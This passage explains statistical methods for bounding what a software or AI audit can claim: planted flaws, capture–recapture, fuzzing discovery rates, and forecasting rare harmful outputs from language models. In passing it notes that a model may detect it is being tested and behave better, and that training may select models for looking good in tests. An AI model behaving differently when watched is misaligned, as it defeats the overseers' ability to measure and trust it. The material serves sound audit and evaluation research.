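The 60% detection rate has so far been an assumption, but an auditor can measure it by planting flaws. Suppose the auditor plants 20 flaws and the readers find 12 of them, along with 30 real ones. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, so the system had about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real flaws, of which about 20 remain. With only 20 planted flaws, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put the total between 38 and 77.

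Planting more flaws would narrow this range but wouldn't correct for planted flaws being easier to find than real ones. If readers catch only 30% of the real flaws, the system had 100 of them, not 50. The way a flaw is planted can greatly affect how easy it is to find, as it did for the behaviours in AuditBench. Code auditors can plant more realistic flaws by restoring mistakes that the system's programmers made and later fixed.

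Planted flaws can also test the ranking, as long as the person planting them hasn't seen it. If only 8 of the 20 end up in the top tenth, the auditor should doubt that 70% of the real flaws are there. Someone must keep a list of the planted flaws and remove every one before release.

### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of flaws from what two independent reviewers find, without planting any flaws first.

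Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 18, which suggests a recall of two thirds. If 20 flaws are two thirds of the total, the total is

20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 26 different flaws, so about 4 should remain.

This estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same hard flaws. Suppose the program also contains 20 flaws that neither could recognise. Their lists would not change, so the formula would still give 30, but 24 flaws would remain instead of 4.

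The estimate can also be far too high if the reviewers look for different things. On OpenMRS, the static tools found 823 vulnerabilities, the other three techniques found 211 between them, and only one was on both lists. The formula would give a total of 173,653. At Lucent, reviewers on the same team often found no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero. Capture–recapture is most useful when reviewers have the same instructions but work separately, and even then the result is best treated as a minimum.

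### No failures in *n* trials

An auditor who runs a system on random inputs and sees no failures can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

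That rate still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The auditor would need three billion clean trials to lower the limit to one in a billion.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. It doesn't apply if users send kinds of input that the trials didn't include, if an attacker chooses the input, or if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better. The test also has to detect failures, which ordinary fuzzers could not do with Heartbleed.

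### The rate of new discoveries

A fuzzer provides information even when nothing fails, because it keeps reaching new parts of the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to discovering species, where a biologist who keeps seeing species for the first time has probably not seen them all.

The usual calculation is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018). The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly

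n₁/N,

where *N* is the number of observations and *n*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million independent random inputs, and 40 paths through the program each occurred only once. The next input then has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of taking a new path. If no input has exposed an error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will.

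If the inputs are independent, the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter upper limit on the error rate in this example, about 1 in 333,000. The discovery rate is more useful for deciding whether to continue. Here the auditor can expect at most about 40 new paths from another million inputs.

The upper bound holds only if the fuzzer counts an input that exposes an error as a new discovery. The malicious heartbeat message ran the same lines as a valid one, so a fuzzer that recorded only which lines ran would not have counted it.

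Coverage-guided fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones, so the inputs aren't independent and the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk.

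Counting pieces of code can produce the opposite error, overstating the chance that another input will reach new code. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this chance from the expected number of new pieces an input covers. If one input enters a function with 30 blocks that no other input has reached, all 30 count as seen once, though the fuzzer has made only one discovery. An auditor who ignores this distinction may keep fuzzing long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

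A campaign may also take a long time to level off. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, mention an experiment in which a week of fuzzing wasn't long enough for this. They calculate in advance how many independent random tests an auditor needs before further tests are unlikely to reach new code. They checked this limit on 7,198 units of Java code and a driving simulator. The limit concerns coverage, so a program tested up to it may still give wrong answers.

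### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

People may send a language model billions of queries a day. A failure rate just below 0.03%, which 10,000 clean trials can't rule out, would mean up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query comes to producing a failure:

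1. The auditor collects several hundred queries of the kind that users are likely to send.
2. For each query, the auditor estimates the probability *p* of the harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by having the model calculate the probability of a particular sentence.
3. The auditor takes the ten highest probabilities and fits a straight line between −ln(−ln *p*) and the logarithm of the number of queries.
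4. The auditor extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

With this kind of line, −ln *p* for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, −ln *p* is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 8 for the worst of 1,000, a factor of 0.8, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is 8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.12. This means that *p*, the probability of a harmful answer, rises from about 1 in 3,000 for the worst of 1,000 queries to about 1 in 170 for the worst of 100,000.

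A failure can also become likely over many queries, even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release a model that isn't ready.

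An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is more useful than none, but that margin is wide for a decision about release. The line depends on only ten queries, and the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase. The method also assumes that users will behave like the test sample, which is doubtful when people are looking for ways around a model's restrictions.

### Making the rare event common

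Some failures are rare even for a fixed prompt, because the model's output is partly random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often such a failure occurs by altering the model's weights until the failure becomes common, then correcting for the change.

Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those answers is 100,000 times as likely as in the original model. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 100 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. At this rate, the auditor would have needed about three million runs of the original to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

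Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In one group of tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of altering the model. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates on the smaller model were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

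The altered model has to produce the failure in all the important ways it can happen. If there are two equally likely ways and it produces only one, the estimate will usually be half the true value. The largest model tested has about 2.6 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models. The auditor also still has to name the failure in advance.

In other cases the model gives a fixed answer to each input, but the inputs vary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating how often random inputs produce a particular output. One searches for inputs that produce it, and the other extrapolates from the scores that the model gives each possible output. Both were better than ordinary sampling, and searching was better than extrapolating.

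If a search finds no input that triggers a rare output, it estimates that output's probability as exactly zero, which an auditor could mistake for proof of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searches often give this zero estimate for the rarest outputs. The paper's method breaks the event of producing such an output into a series of easier steps inside the model's activations. If each of six steps has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the whole event has a 1 in a million chance.

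On small models with one to four layers, Parulekar and Liu's method usually had the lowest error when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. They suggest choosing a method according to which mistake is worse. For a catastrophic failure, an auditor may prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

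### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studied the 32-weight network, wants to estimate a model's failure rate without running the model. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers explains that a good estimate should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Training may have selected a model for looking good in tests, so ARC doesn't want to rely on test results alone.

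The method follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network at once. If a neuron's total is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, its average output can be calculated without trying any inputs. It is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method does this kind of calculation for every neuron in a layer, tracks how the neurons vary together, and uses the results to start the next layer's calculations.

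Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on simple networks with random weights. They estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Sampling with that much computation is practically useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method had an error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

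The advantage over sampling shrinks in deeper networks. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method for estimating average outputs were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the group hasn't seriously tried to make it fast.

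The networks in these tests had not been trained. Training creates relationships between neurons that the algorithm doesn't track, and ARC hasn't yet found a general way to include them. ARC says that matching sampling on its trained network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough. It also expects to need records from training, since a developer might be able to scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could analyse it from the weights alone.

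In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than people make its work obsolete. He writes that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of maths problem is to run the model and count. An auditor of a current language model therefore has to rely on samples and forecasts, and accept their limits.

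### What the report can claim

An audit that finds nothing can support a claim about a specified kind of failure in a specified part of the system, with a measured chance of detection. Suppose readers with a recall of 60% go through every line once and find no flaws. If there had been four flaws, the chance of missing them all would have been 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that there are at most three. If recall was really 39%, the lower end of the range estimated from the 20 planted flaws, the limit rises to six. Both limits apply only to flaws about as easy to find as the planted ones, and not to any that an attacker designed to escape this audit.

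The reports below use numbers from this section's examples where possible, and assume that each audit found nothing:

| Audit | Wording it can justify |
|---|---|
| One reading of every line | "We read all 500,000 lines once for ways to reach patients' records. With 95% confidence, at most three flaws remain that are as easy to find as the ones we planted." |
| Three readings of the top-ranked tenth | "We found no such flaws in these 50,000 lines. We did not examine the other 450,000." |
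| Random third of the low-ranked code | "With 95% confidence, the low-ranked code contained at most 13 such flaws, if they were scattered." |
| Machine-checked proof | "The code meets the attached specification if the listed assumptions hold." |
| Comparison with a trusted original | "We found no differences from the original. Any faults in the original are still there." |
| 10,000 random trials | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of inputs like these cause a failure that our test can detect." |
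| Fuzzing with independent inputs | "We estimate that the next input has a 1 in 25,000 chance of taking a new path. None of the inputs so far has caused a crash." |
| Search for hidden behaviour in a model | "Our method found planted behaviours in 58% of runs on test models. We don't know its recall for behaviours that nobody planted." |
| Forecast from a sample of queries | "If users behave like our sample, the worst of 100,000 queries has about a 1 in 170 chance of a harmful answer. Forecasts like this are often wrong by a factor of ten." |

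Each statement applies only to the version the auditor examined, so the report should identify that version by its revision number or, for a model, a checksum of the weights.
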